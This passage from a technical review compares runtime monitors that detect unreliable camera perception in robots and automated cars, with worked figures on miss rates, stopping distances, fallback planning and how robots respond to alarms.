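This list takes a minute to read, and a careful certifier could find and ask about the gap in it. If the camera is badly out of focus but the exposure is normal, the high-frequency rule returns "bad". The second exception doesn't apply, because it requires that rule to return "warning". The patches, the largest bin and the number of filled bins all look normal, so the fourth exception applies and the verdict is "good". The developer may have wanted to overrule the high-frequency rule, which had done no better than accepting every image in the earlier three-grade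 test.

The bottom-up method starts from the training images. A program can try every combination of rule results on them, and the developer then adds the best combinations to the list and repeats the search. The third method, which the team calls inferred learning, starts from a trained decision tree. The developer looks at which rules the tree relies on most and uses this to write the exceptions and to give some rules more weight in the default.

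### Trees against hand-written combinations

A decision tree can also do the merging itself. If training is unchecked, the tree grows branches for individual odd images, so the team pruned the branches that did not help on images held out from training. They trained some trees on the three-level grades and others on the raw numbers behind those grades.

The comparison used two sets of 406 images, one from farmland and one from a small indoor robot, with usability labels from 1 (unusable) to 5. Over 200 random splits, the top-down and bottom-up combinations did too poorly for the team to consider them feasible. Inferred learning did better and took the programmer less time. The decision trees beat all three, and trees that used raw numbers beat trees that used grades.

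The team did not write new manual rules for each split, so the test sets included some of the images used to write the rules. This favoured the manual rules, but the trees still performed better. The trees had an advantage in their input, because the manual combinations used only three possible grades per rule. Under the earlier thresholds, an image with 11% of its pixels in the fullest bin and one with 50% both get a warning, and only a tree given the raw numbers can treat them differently. The result also depends on the programmer's skill, and a test of one set of manual rules cannot separate that from the effect of the method.

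Raw numbers are the better input, but they make the tree slightly harder to review than grades do. Nobody chose the thresholds in a tree built on raw numbers, so a reviewer has to work out why each one lies where it does. A tree built on grades reads much like the developer's list, with branches such as "if the blur rule gives a warning". The team regards hand-written rules and learned trees as complementary. A developer could keep a separate rule for one specific hazard, such as a covered lens, and use the tree for the overall verdict.

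### A decision tree in front of YOLO

For the second stage, the team used a golf ball collecting robot built by Conpleks Innovation. In August 2017, an operator drove it by remote control at Odense Airport while up to two people moved around in front of it. The team also deliberately degraded the camera's view by shining light into the lens, covering it, smearing it with grass, dirt and water, and holding plastic in front of it. They simulated a frozen camera by covering the lens as well, so the recordings include black images but not the more dangerous case of a camera that keeps sending the same clear picture.

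One researcher graded the 4,471 recorded images for usability and only afterwards noted whether the detector YOLOv2 had found a person in each. The detector ran on a Jetson TX2, a small computer suited to robots, but only on the recordings, so its output never steered the machine.

The team drew training, test and validation sets 192 times. Each set had 545 images, 109 for each usability grade. Pruned trees had a higher F1 than unpruned trees on both sets of unseen images, and the difference was significant at the 1% level in a paired t-test. That test overstates the certainty because all 192 draws use images from the same two days, and frames taken moments apart can be in the training set and the test set of the same draw.

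The robot was supposed to stop whenever the image was unusable or showed a person. The team compared the detector alone with two policies for the tree:

- Refusing only bad images removed about 218 of the 545 images in a test set, the number with the two lowest grades. The detector still handled about 60%.
- Trusting only good images also removed the warnings. Because of the soft boundaries, the 327 images of grades 2 to 4 can all fall into the warning class. In the extreme case, only the 109 images with the top grade remain, which is 20% of the set.

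The team reports that the layer drastically reduced the number of missed people but lowered performance by an amount that depends on the acceptable level of risk. They measured this loss as uptime cost, the share of top-grade images that the layer refuses. The measure is lenient because it leaves out grade 4 images, which the soft boundaries allow to count as warnings. A layer that trusted only the 109 best images would have an uptime cost of zero, although the robot would stand still for four images out of five.

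### Twenty misses and 202

Before testing the trees, the team checked the usability labels against the detector's results on the full set of recordings.

| | Good images with people | Bad images with people |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,942 | 607 |
| YOLO found at least one person | 1,922 | 405 |
| YOLO found nobody | 20 | 202 |
| Share missed | 1.0% | 33.3% |

A layer that rejected every bad image and no good ones would remove 202 of these 222 misses, or 91%. The share of images with a miss would fall from 8.7% overall to 1.0% among those the layer accepted. The layer would also reject 405 images in which YOLO had detected a person, about two for every miss it removed.

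The two detections discarded per miss cause no lost work under the team's stopping policy, because the robot would have stopped for the detected person anyway. Work is lost on bad images of an empty scene, where YOLO correctly reported nobody and the robot could have driven on, but the table leaves those images out. Uptime cost, by contrast, can overstate lost work, because it counts a refused top-grade image as lost operation even if a person in view would have stopped the robot.

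The definition of a miss also suits only a robot that stops whenever it detects anyone. If two people were in view and YOLO found one, the image counted as a success, but a robot that steers around people needs to find both.

Almost a quarter of the images with people were bad because the team had spent part of two days deliberately spoiling them. On a working robot the share should be much lower, so the layer would help less. The next table keeps the two miss rates from the recordings and changes only the share of bad images. It assumes the layer recognises every bad image.

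| Bad images, as a share of all images with people | Missed without a layer | Missed with the layer | Misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.8% (the recordings) | 8.7% | 0.8% | 91% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 25% |

If one image in a hundred is bad, three-quarters of the misses remain even when the layer judges image quality perfectly. To estimate how much such a layer would help its robot, a team therefore needs to know how often the lens gets dirty, and it cannot get that figure from the staged recordings.

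The training labels also matter. The tree learned to predict a person's opinion of the image, whereas monitors like that of Zimmermann and colleagues learn from the detector's errors. YOLO was right on two-thirds of the bad images with people, and a tree trained on YOLO's errors might have kept some of them, such as those with only a thin film of water on the lens. The field-robot team argues that a correct detection does not make an image usable. This is reasonable for a nearly black frame in which the detector happens to find someone, because it may miss the person in the next frame. But the study did not compare the two kinds of label, which would have been easy to do with the same images and rule values. Only one person graded the images, so it is also unclear how much a second grader would have disagreed.

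In both stages, the layer that came out ahead was a learned combination of hand-written tests.

### Fuzzy rules against a neural network

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares a readable monitor with several alternatives that use the same inputs. The images come from cars, and the detector is a version of YOLOv5. The monitors receive eight descriptions of the conditions, without the pixels or the detector's activations: the weather, the type of scene, the time of day, whether the image is blurry, whether it is low in contrast, and scores for brightness, clearness and contrast. Each monitor learned from 6,127 images to predict whether the detector had missed an object, and was tested on another 2,626.

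The readable monitor consists of ten fuzzy rules, which apply to a degree instead of simply being true or false. Each rule has a prototype, a typical set of conditions such as a dark but clear night on a city street. The degree to which new conditions match it is

μ = 1 / (1 + d² / σ²)

where d is the distance from the prototype and σ describes how widely the rule's training examples spread around it. An exact match gives 1, and a distance of σ gives one half. The second part of the rule is a weighted sum of the eight conditions, which yields the prediction.

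The algorithm learned the prototypes and weights in these rules from the data, so the rules are not hand-written. A reviewer can judge from a photograph whether each prototype makes sense, but the weights are no easier to interpret than those of any other fitted model.

Two of the ten prototypes represented unreliable detection, one on a clear city street at night and one on an overcast city street by day. Salvi and colleagues excluded these conditions from the permitted range of operation, which left 87% of the test images. They compared their monitor with a neural network, a decision tree and naive Bayes, a simple method that treats each condition as a separate piece of evidence.

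Their results use safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. In theory, gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same detector and images, but the sum is 0.414 for the fuzzy monitor and the decision tree, and 0.475 for the neural network and naive Bayes. These totals are consistent with dividing the same 1,088 images with a miss by 2,626 images for the first pair and by about 2,291 (the permitted 87%) for the second. Multiplying each row by its own divisor turns the scores back into counts. A fifth monitor, which raised alarms at random, fits neither total and is left out here.

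| Monitor | Alarms | Misses caught, of 1,088 | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 84 | 46 (4%) | 55% |
| Neural network | 189 | 75 (7%) | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | 900 | 423 (39%) | 47% |
| Decision tree | 1,050 | 508 (47%) | 48% |

If all the monitors judged the 2,291 permitted images, 47% of the images they judged contained a miss, so random alarms would be correct 47% of the time. Alarms from naive Bayes and the decision tree were correct about that often, and those from the neural network less often. The fuzzy monitor's alarms were correct somewhat more often, but it caught only one miss in 24.

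Salvi and colleagues consider the low availability cost of their monitor its main advantage, but that cost is low largely because the monitor rarely raises an alarm. They argue that its safety gain is small because the detector already works reliably in the permitted conditions. However, the detector misses at least one object in almost half of the permitted images, so this explanation does not hold for misses in general.

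It is more plausible for the second test, which counts only the 13 dangerous misses, in which the detector missed a stopped car in the path ahead. The last column gives the average number of these misses that the same number of randomly timed alarms would catch, again assuming 2,291 images.

| Monitor | Alarms | Dangerous misses caught, of 13 | Expected from random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 84 | 0 | 0.5 |
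| Naive Bayes | 900 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Decision tree | 1,042 | 3 | 5.9 |
| Neural network | 1,772 | 11 | 10.1 |

The neural network appears to win clearly, with 11 catches against none for the fuzzy rules. But it raised an alarm on 77% of the images, more than nine times as often as in the first test, and random alarms at that rate would have caught about ten. None of the monitors did noticeably better than chance. (The text of the paper credits naive Bayes with the highest safety gain here, but its own figures give that place to the neural network.)

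The comparison therefore favours neither readable rules nor neural networks. The eight conditions probably contain too little information for any method to use. Whether a detector misses a particular car also depends on how far away the car is and what stands in front of it, which the inputs don't include.

The readable monitor does have one practical benefit, which is that a reviewer can quickly see which factor in its safety argument is unrealistic and ask for a better one. Salvi and colleagues turned the monitor's prototypes into a written list of permitted and excluded conditions, and built the argument on that list. They multiplied a miss rate of 23% by the chance that a stopped car appears in a frame (0.22%, for one such car every 500 metres at 40 kilometres per hour) and by a crash probability of 1. This gives a crash risk of 0.051% per frame, or about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames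 per second. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since they say the car would hit the obstacle only after 14 misses in a row.

### Eighteen tests and three ways to interpret them

A learned method can also identify which part of a perception system has failed. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, compared three ways of doing this from the same hand-written tests. They used a simulated car running Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo has separate modules for detecting obstacles by lidar, camera and radar, and a fourth module that fuses their results into one list.

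The 18 tests compare these four outputs in pairs. There are six pairs, and each has one test for the number of obstacles, one for their positions and one for their classes. Positions may differ by up to 2.5 metres. The test for missed objects looks at the area that both sensors cover and fails if the two counts differ:

fail if |A| ≠ |B|

where A and B are the two sets of obstacles. If the camera overlooks a pedestrian and also reports an obstacle that is not there, its count is still right and the test passes.

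A failed test shows only that one of the two outputs is probably wrong. The deterministic method finds the smallest set of faults that would explain all the failed tests. Suppose the camera misses a pedestrian who appears in the other three outputs. The three tests that involve the camera fail, and the other three pass. A single camera fault explains all three failures, whereas an explanation without it would need faults in all three other outputs.

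Now suppose the fusion module follows the camera and drops the pedestrian too. Four tests fail, because camera and fusion each disagree with lidar and radar. Perhaps the camera and the fusion module both missed a person, or perhaps lidar and radar both reported one who does not exist. Each explanation needs two faults, so the smallest-set method has no reason to prefer either. A theorem in the paper reflects this limit. For pairwise tests that always fail when exactly one of the two outputs is wrong, one of its conditions for identifying k faults with certainty is

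k ≤ (N − 1) / 2

where N is the number of possible faults. With four outputs that may each have a wrong obstacle count, this guarantees the identification of only one fault. A robot that stops for any disagreement does not need to know which explanation is right. The answer matters if it could carry on safely with the sensors that still work.

The probabilistic method can break such ties, because it learns from labelled examples how often each fault occurs and how reliably each test responds. If camera faults are common and false lidar obstacles are rare, the first explanation becomes more likely. Its model of a test, called Noisy-OR, multiplies one factor for each output. The probability of a pass is the product of (1 − d) for every faulty output and (1 − a) for every sound one, where d is the chance that the test responds to a fault and a is the chance of a false alarm. With d = 0.9 and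 a = 0.05 for both outputs, the test fails with these probabilities:

| State of the two outputs | Probability that the test fails |
|---|---|
| Both sound | 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 10% |
| One faulty | 1 − 0.10 × 0.95 = 90.5% |
| Both faulty | 1 − 0.10 × 0.10 = 99% |

The last row is wrong in the most dangerous case, when both detectors overlook the same pedestrian, so their counts agree and the test passes. Changing the values cannot fix this as long as d is larger than a, because a second fault then always makes the test more likely to fail in the model. Antonante and colleagues point out that two detectors can fail in the same way without triggering any test, but they found Noisy-OR particularly effective in their experiments. It should work best where the sensors rarely make the same error, which may be true of lidar and camera in good visibility.

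The third method trains a graph neural network to do the whole step from test results to faults. The network works on a graph that connects the possible faults to the tests that check them. The probabilistic method learns only four numbers for each test, 72 in all, plus the frequency of each fault, and the deterministic method learns no numbers. A reviewer could check whether each of the 72 numbers is plausible, but this would make little sense for the network's weights.

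Several of these monitors identified faults more accurately than common baselines, usually in less than five milliseconds. In realistic simulated scenarios, they also raised the alarm early enough for the car to stop before an accident. Linking the tests of two consecutive moments improved the results slightly. The simulator supplied perfect labels, and the team designed the scenarios to strain the perception system, so accuracy on ordinary drives could differ.

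The paper also gives a bound on how far a method's average number of mistakes can exceed the number measured on labelled examples. With 95% confidence, the excess is at most

N × √( ln(40) / (2n) )

where n is the number of independent examples. The simulated system has 16 possible faults. With 1,000 examples, a method could therefore make up to 0.69 more mistakes per moment than it did in the test. Bringing this down to 0.1 takes about 47,000 examples.

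### What each comparison holds equal

| Comparison | Data | Signals | Operating point | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual combinations and decision trees | Same images, though some behind the manual rules return in the tests | Same rules, but the best trees get raw numbers | Not matched | High for both, with learned thresholds in the trees |
| YOLO with and without a tree | Same images | The layer adds image rules | Two policies | High for the tree |
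| Fuzzy rules and other classifiers | Same images, but inconsistent divisors | Same eight conditions | From 84 to 1,772 alarms | Readable prototypes, learned weights |
| Three ways to identify faults | Same simulated system | Same 18 tests | No shared threshold | From no learned numbers to a neural network |

Apart from the test of YOLO with and without a layer, these studies mostly compare ways of combining signals and provide little evidence about which signals a safety layer should use. Robot builders most need a comparison between image rules and a monitor of the detector's activations, using the same frames, the same detector and the same definition of a miss. The golf-ball robot's recordings would have allowed a modest version of this comparison, since they contain at least 222 images in which YOLO found none of the people present.

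Such a test would have to match the operating points, for example by setting both monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate on separate images and then counting the misses each one catches. It would also need enough misses, because a monitor that catches 11 of 13 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 55% to 98% (95% confidence interval). An engineer needs roughly 200 independent misses per monitor to tell an 80% catch rate from a 90% one, or somewhat fewer if both monitors run on the same images.

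Readability should be tested separately. All these teams judged it themselves, and none asked certifiers to find a planted error in a rule list, a tree or a set of fuzzy prototypes. The top-down list that passes a badly blurred image would be a good first test case.

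## Trials in which the alarm changes what the robot does

Comparisons on recorded frames only test whether the monitor raises an alarm, but the harm avoided and the time lost depend on what the robot does next. If the detector misses a person behind a fence, nobody gets hurt. A false alarm on a single frame can delay the robot by several minutes if it stops and an operator has to walk over to restart it.

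The spacing of false alarms matters even more if the robot waits before it drives on. At ten frames per second, the 5% false-alarm rate of Zimmermann and colleagues would mean 30 false alarms a minute. If the robot must go five seconds without an alarm before it restarts, 30 alarms in consecutive frames would stop it for eight seconds, while alarms two seconds apart would keep it stopped indefinitely.

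Most misses also lie off the robot's path. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that of 93,030 labelled obstacles in recorded drives by Waymo's cars, the car could have hit only 7,565 (8%) within the time it needed to stop. The detector's confidence is a poor guide to which obstacles pose a risk. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), confidence explained 9% of the variation in risk from moment to moment, while the geometry of the obstacles explained 37%. People came closest to the robot (0.91 metres on average) and received the highest confidence, so a robot that kept a wider margin around uncertain detections would have given people the narrowest margin.

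### Stopping distance

An alarm has to come before the robot is too close to stop. The distance it needs is

D = v × L + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, L is the delay between the first sign of danger and the start of braking, and a is the deceleration. If a robot drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, braking alone takes 75 centimetres.

The delay before a robot responds varies much more between systems than the brakes do. *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) reports that a four-legged patrol robot responds to an obstacle in less than 0.2 seconds. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the most computationally demanding monitors manage about one check a second, and diagnosis can take so long that the delay causes a collision. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a check by a vision-language model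 takes about three seconds.

| Delay | Distance before braking starts | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.30 m | 1.05 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 1.50 m |
| 1 s | 1.50 m | 2.25 m |
| 3 s | 4.50 m | 5.25 m |

If someone steps out 1.3 metres ahead, a robot with a 0.2-second delay stops 25 centimetres short of them. With a 0.5-second delay, it hits the person at 0.77 metres per second, about half its original speed. Per-frame scoring could count both alarms as correct.

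A slow check can still work if the robot moves slowly. The robot that uses the three-second check drives at no more than 0.35 metres per second and looks four metres ahead. It travels about one metre during each check, so it can examine an obstacle three times before reaching it.

A monitor can also score well by recognising trouble that has already begun. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested signals for predicting collisions in simulated robots that follow written directions. The robot's movement history reached an AUROC of 0.862–0.981, and the depth of the scene ahead reached 0.759–0.832. But the history works because a step that was blocked once is usually blocked again, so it cannot warn of the first contact. At positions where the robot had not yet been blocked, depth still reached an AUROC of 0.714–0.851, while that of the navigation model's own scores fell to 0.478–0.645.

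### One monitor, two verdicts

Guerin and colleagues measured how much a per-frame score can differ from the outcome of a drive. In their simulation, a car drives along a city street and a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. YOLOv5 detects pedestrians, and the car brakes if a detection box overlaps a zone in front of it. The monitor stops the car if the image loses too much contrast or a box appears too suddenly. They ran the scene 53 times, for 220 time steps each, with 12 kinds of image fault, including smoke, sun flare and missing blocks of pixels.

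| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught 76% of the frames with an error and raised a false alarm on about 9% of the frames without one. About 8 of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor. It prevented about 4 of these accidents but reduced availability by 80%.

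The simulation may overstate how much the alarm hinders the car, because a single alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. A car that drove on when the image cleared would be hindered less. The simulation also overstates the safety benefit, because the car stops from one frame to the next. With a realistic braking distance, some of the four rescues would probably have come too late.

The drone test by Guerin and colleagues replays 70 aerial images and five altered copies of each, 420 in total. When a drone has to make an emergency landing, a network labels every pixel and proposes landing sites. The monitor examines each site again at full resolution and rejects those that contain road or building. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed 80.5% of the hazard when sites were scored individually, but only 34% (0.108 of 0.320) when the score was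 based on where the drone would finally have come down, because rejecting a good site can leave the drone with a worse one.

### Planning around places where vision fails

A robot can also use a warning to choose another route before it is in danger. In *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception*, Rabiee, Basich and colleagues (2021) tested this on a Clearpath Husky, a wheeled robot that finds obstacles with a stereo camera. Its distance estimates come from a conventional image-matching algorithm, which can fail on blank walls and shiny surfaces. A neural network predicts from patches of the image where the estimates will be wrong. It was trained by comparing the estimates with a depth camera's readings, so nobody had to label the images.

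Two further networks use the suspicious patches to estimate the probability of a failed journey. A failure can be catastrophic, such as a collision, or recoverable, such as getting stuck in front of an obstacle that is not there. The warning counts only if both networks detect a risk.

The robot's map consists of places joined by paths, and each path has a travel time t and a probability of failure p. If recovering from a failure takes time C, the path takes t + p × C on average. A corridor with a travel time of 20 seconds and a 10% chance of a five-minute failure therefore takes 50 seconds on average, so the robot should prefer a safe detour of 40 seconds.

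The robot updates p after each pass, using the log-odds, which are log(p / (1 − p)):

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the latest warning − log-odds assumed at the start

Suppose the robot starts with a failure probability of 1% for every path, and the networks estimate 10% each time it uses a certain corridor. The robot's estimate for that corridor rises to 10% after the first pass, 55% after the second and 93% after the third. Because weak warnings add up, the robot will also abandon a corridor if the same harmless poster confuses the networks on every pass.

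Rabiee and colleagues compared their method with a planner that learns only from the robot's own past failures on each path.

| Test | Tasks | Tasks completed, with prediction | Tasks completed, from past failures only | Catastrophic failures avoided, with prediction | Catastrophic failures avoided, from past failures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor maze, physical | 11 | 100% | 73% | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
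| Floor of a building, physical | 20 | 100% | 80% | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Simulated town | 100 | 97% | 83% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

The safer behavior added almost no time. On tasks that both methods completed, the average duration was between 2% shorter and 4% longer than with a planner that had the true failure probabilities from the start. In the maze, the planner that learned from past failures took 22% longer because it had to get stuck before it could learn.

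In the simulated town, the networks recognised a coming failure a little more than 70% of the time, but the robot avoided 93% of the catastrophic failures. One correct warning probably kept the robot off the same path in all later tasks, and scoring each prediction separately does not measure that benefit.

These are the strongest physical results described here for a vision monitor on a ground robot, but there are few of them. Even if all 14 catastrophic failures in the physical tests were independent, avoiding every one is compatible with a true success rate of 77%, and several probably involved the same obstacle. The causes of the failures also stayed in place, whereas a person the detector misses in one corridor may be in another a minute later.

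### Keeping a fallback within reach

Stopping helps only if the robot is somewhere it can safely stop. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller that ensures this before any alarm. The controller uses model predictive control, which means planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first and then planning again. At every step it needs two plans, one that uses the camera to continue the task and one that reaches a safe state without the camera. It adjusts the first plan so that the second always exists.

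In one simulation, a drone has to cross a busy road on which it must not land. It slows down before the road and crosses only after finding an emergency path to the far side. Another drone, whose controller looked for a fallback only after the camera had failed, came down on the road. Both drones had a perfect monitor, so the difference came entirely from the planning. A warehouse robot could apply the same principle by entering a forklift lane only if it could clear the lane without its camera.

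Sinha and colleagues tested a real monitor on a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The steering network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, and the test added rain, snow and darkness. The monitor reconstructs each image with a network trained on the same clear mornings. If the reconstruction is poor, it raises an alarm and the aircraft brakes to a standstill. The team calibrated the alarm threshold on 100 runs and tested it on 900.

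With the limit on missed perception failures set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would otherwise have done so. Even at a limit of 5%, the monitor hardly ever stopped an aircraft whose perception was working. Most of the needless stops came from real perception errors that would have done no harm.

The method also avoids the problem of near-identical neighbouring frames. Because the first alarm ends the run, only the first perception failure in each run matters, and each run can serve as one calibration example. A limit of 5% then requires at least 20 calibration runs with a failure. However, the aircraft cannot return to normal operation after an alarm. If a passing shower triggered the alarm on a delivery robot with this rule, the robot would stay stopped in the street until someone came to restart it.

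### A lidar check that can apply the brakes

Bansal and colleagues check a neural detector with a simple lidar algorithm. The algorithm separates points on the ground from those above it and groups the latter into obstacles, without classifying them. If it finds an obstacle that the neural detector has not reported and the car could hit, the safety layer brakes.

An engineer can calculate how far away this algorithm will reliably find an obstacle of a given height. That distance, less a safety margin, is the stopping distance D available to the car, and solving the stopping formula for speed gives the highest safe speed:

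v = √(a²L² + 2aD) − aL

For the rear of a saloon car, 75 centimetres high, the calculated speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 metres, far less than the lidar's nominal range of 100 metres. The calculation assumes a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the team measured up to 48 milliseconds for the two parts of the check together. With that delay, the limit falls to 17.4 metres per second.

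The team then ran 2,400 simulations with the driving software Apollo, in which a car approached a stopped vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second from 10 to 100 metres away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the obstacle from the neural detector's output. Below the calculated limit, these runs ended as well as runs in which the car braked immediately. The car still crashed when it started too close for braking to prevent it, for example at 15 metres per second from 10 metres away. Above the limit, it crashed more often than a car that braked immediately.

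With a working detector, the car can steer around the stopped vehicle. After an override, the layer prevents a collision, but the car can only wait behind the vehicle. In a fault-free run past a vehicle in the next lane, the layer caused some extra braking. The car slowed markedly only when the lidar found the vehicle before the neural detector did.

On the Waymo recordings, an automatic comparison matched 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that mattered. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. They attributed 153 to labels larger than the object and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split in two. All the scenes had clear weather, and the count covers only missed obstacles, not needless braking.

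The guarantee covers obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a person walking towards the car. The layer corrects only missing detections and therefore releases the brakes once the neural detector detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it.

### Waiting until the last safe moment

A robot that waits before reacting to an alarm loses nothing if the alarm is false and disappears by itself. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea in a design with two or three complete driving systems. Each system builds its own picture of the surroundings and plans its own path, and an arbiter checks every path against every picture. If any picture shows a collision ahead, the arbiter calculates how much time remains before an emergency manoeuvre would come too late.

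The arbiter leaves the preferred system in charge while more than 1.5 seconds remain. At 1.5 seconds it can switch to the second system, and at 1.0 second to the third, provided their plans are safe. At 0.4 seconds it triggers the emergency manoeuvre. In one run, the first system estimated a pedestrian's position as too far from the road. The arbiter kept that system in charge at 1.6 seconds and switched to the second at 1.5 seconds, so the car did not need to make an emergency stop.

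Hanselaar and colleagues compared six designs in simulated traffic at 8 to 25 metres per second. They made one or two of the systems miss a pedestrian or a car, or report a pedestrian who did not exist.

| Design | Reached the goal when one system missed an object | Collided when two systems missed it | Reached the goal despite a false pedestrian in its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driving system, no check | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
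| Second system that can only brake | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Planner uses only space that two systems call free | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two extra systems that limit one planner | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety Shell with two systems | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety Shell with three systems | 100% | 0% | 100% |

When only one system missed the object, every design with a check avoided all collisions, but the designs differed in whether the car could continue. For the false pedestrian, the brake-only design braked at 8 metres per second squared on average, compared with 0.2 for the Safety Shell.

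The zeros in the third column result from the set-up, in which the third system always worked. Low sun or a shared sensor could affect all three systems at once. *Physical AI* warns that a shared fault in sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the monitor's decision to let the robot move and the assumptions behind the fallback.

Waiting also uses up the safety margin. The robot in the stopping-distance example, which has a 0.2-second delay, could wait until it was 1.05 metres from an obstacle. If a wet floor reduced its braking from 1.5 to 1 metre per second squared, it would hit the obstacle at 0.87 metres per second. A robot that waits therefore needs a cautious estimate of how hard it can brake.

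A simpler way to wait before responding is to average several camera frames. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (Shih, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory robot that projects a laser line on the floor and uses a camera to look for gaps in it. The system averages three frames to suppress flicker. At 50 frames per second, this delays the response by 20 milliseconds, during which a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3 centimetres. With the same filter at ten frames per second, it would travel 15 centimetres.

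### Physical runs on ground robots

Shih and colleagues placed tools, parts, shoes and other objects across the laser line, about 50 centimetres from the robot and in four orientations. The system missed fewer than 5% of them, mainly rubber bands and thin cable ties. The test measured whether the system gave a warning, not whether the robot stopped. With the brakes assumed above, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 75 centimetres to stop even if it brakes immediately, so a check at this range would protect people only at about 1 metre per second or less.

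In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026), a small Clearpath Jackal robot crossed a 3-by-3-metre junction while a second robot approached. When the predicted risk of a collision rose, the software reduced the space the robot was allowed to drive in. The robot crossed without a collision in all three scenarios. In the two for which the paper gives details, it took about 13 seconds and kept 9 and 26 centimetres away from the other robot. However, a motion-capture system supplied both robots' positions 60 times a second, so the trial did not include the errors of a camera or a neural detector.

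None of these physical trials combines a neural person detector with a monitor that stops a moving ground robot. The best evidence on the full sequence from alarm to recovery comes from other kinds of robot. *Introspective Perception* (2016) describes a drone with a learned failure alarm that flew through woodland at 1.5 metres per second and covered significantly more distance between pilot interventions than an earlier system without the alarm. In *RoboMonitor* (2026), 18 failures occurred in 40 physical trials of a robot packing reels. The monitor detected 15 of the failures (83%) with no false triggers, but the robot recovered from only 13 (72%), so counting alarms alone would overstate the success rate.

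### Stop, slow, go around or ask

A full stop is the easiest response to verify, but it can greatly reduce the work a robot completes without making it safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared responses at a fixed alarm threshold. Holding still lowered the task completion rate by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, without improving the hazard rate. Two gentler responses, which changed the robot's command as little as possible, raised the hazard rate by 9 to 33 points without completing significantly more tasks. The robot was a recycling machine, so these numbers will not apply to a mobile robot, but the same comparison would be easy to run on one.

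Slowing down delays the robot less than stopping. In *GenerativeMPC* (2026), a robot reduced its speed limit from 0.25 to 0.10 metres per second near a person, and a five-metre journey took 46 seconds instead of 32. Slowing down also shortens the stopping distance, and braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the robot in the earlier example slows from 1.5 to 0.75 metres per second, with a 0.5-second delay before braking, its stopping distance falls from 1.50 to 0.56 metres. But the robot is still moving, so a person it never detects is still at risk.

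The response can also depend on what the robot has found. Shih and colleagues propose a table in which the robot stops for any part of a person, stops for or drives around a forklift, and drives over small items such as washers or paper. This avoids many stops but makes the robot depend on the classifier again. The table lists gloves both as small tools, for which the robot continues, and as safety equipment, for which it stops or goes around. If the classifier mistakes a gloved hand for an empty glove, a robot following the small-tools entry will drive over the hand.

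Switching to another sensor or driving system keeps the robot working if the backup can do the whole job. In the Safety Shell simulations, the third driving system could drive no faster than 50 kilometres per hour. When the other two wrongly predicted the movement of a merging car, the three-system design still avoided every collision but reached the goal in time in only 94% of the runs.

Replanning requires a safe alternative. The planner in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) avoids parts of the image where perception is weak. If no path remains, the robot backs up slightly and turns away, which is safe only if it can also see behind itself. Caution can also keep a robot from reaching its goal. In the simulations of *DUGM-R* (2026), a standard planner collided in about 3% of runs but ran out of time in 61%. The paper's method,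 which adds a recovery manoeuvre when the risk rises, collided in 13% and reached the goal in 77%.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) puts these responses in a fixed order. When no proposed action is acceptable, the robot brakes, reverses to the last position where it had a safe option, searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take over. The paper calls for reporting both the collision rate and how often the robot reaches each step, because a robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time.

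The decision to ask a person for help can also be made before the journey. Rahman and colleagues describe a system that used earlier visits to predict how well a robot's pedestrian detector would work at each place, and let the robot drive itself only where the predicted performance was good enough. During a journey, the operator needs time to understand the scene, so the robot should reach a safe state before it asks for help.

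Handing control to a remote operator can also add risk. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports safety tests of the humanoid robot Pepper for use in a public library. When driving autonomously, the robot had a target speed of 0.3 metres per second. Under remote control it drove faster and its impact force exceeded the acceptable limit, so a handover to a person also needs a speed limit.

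## Standards, industrial systems and accidents

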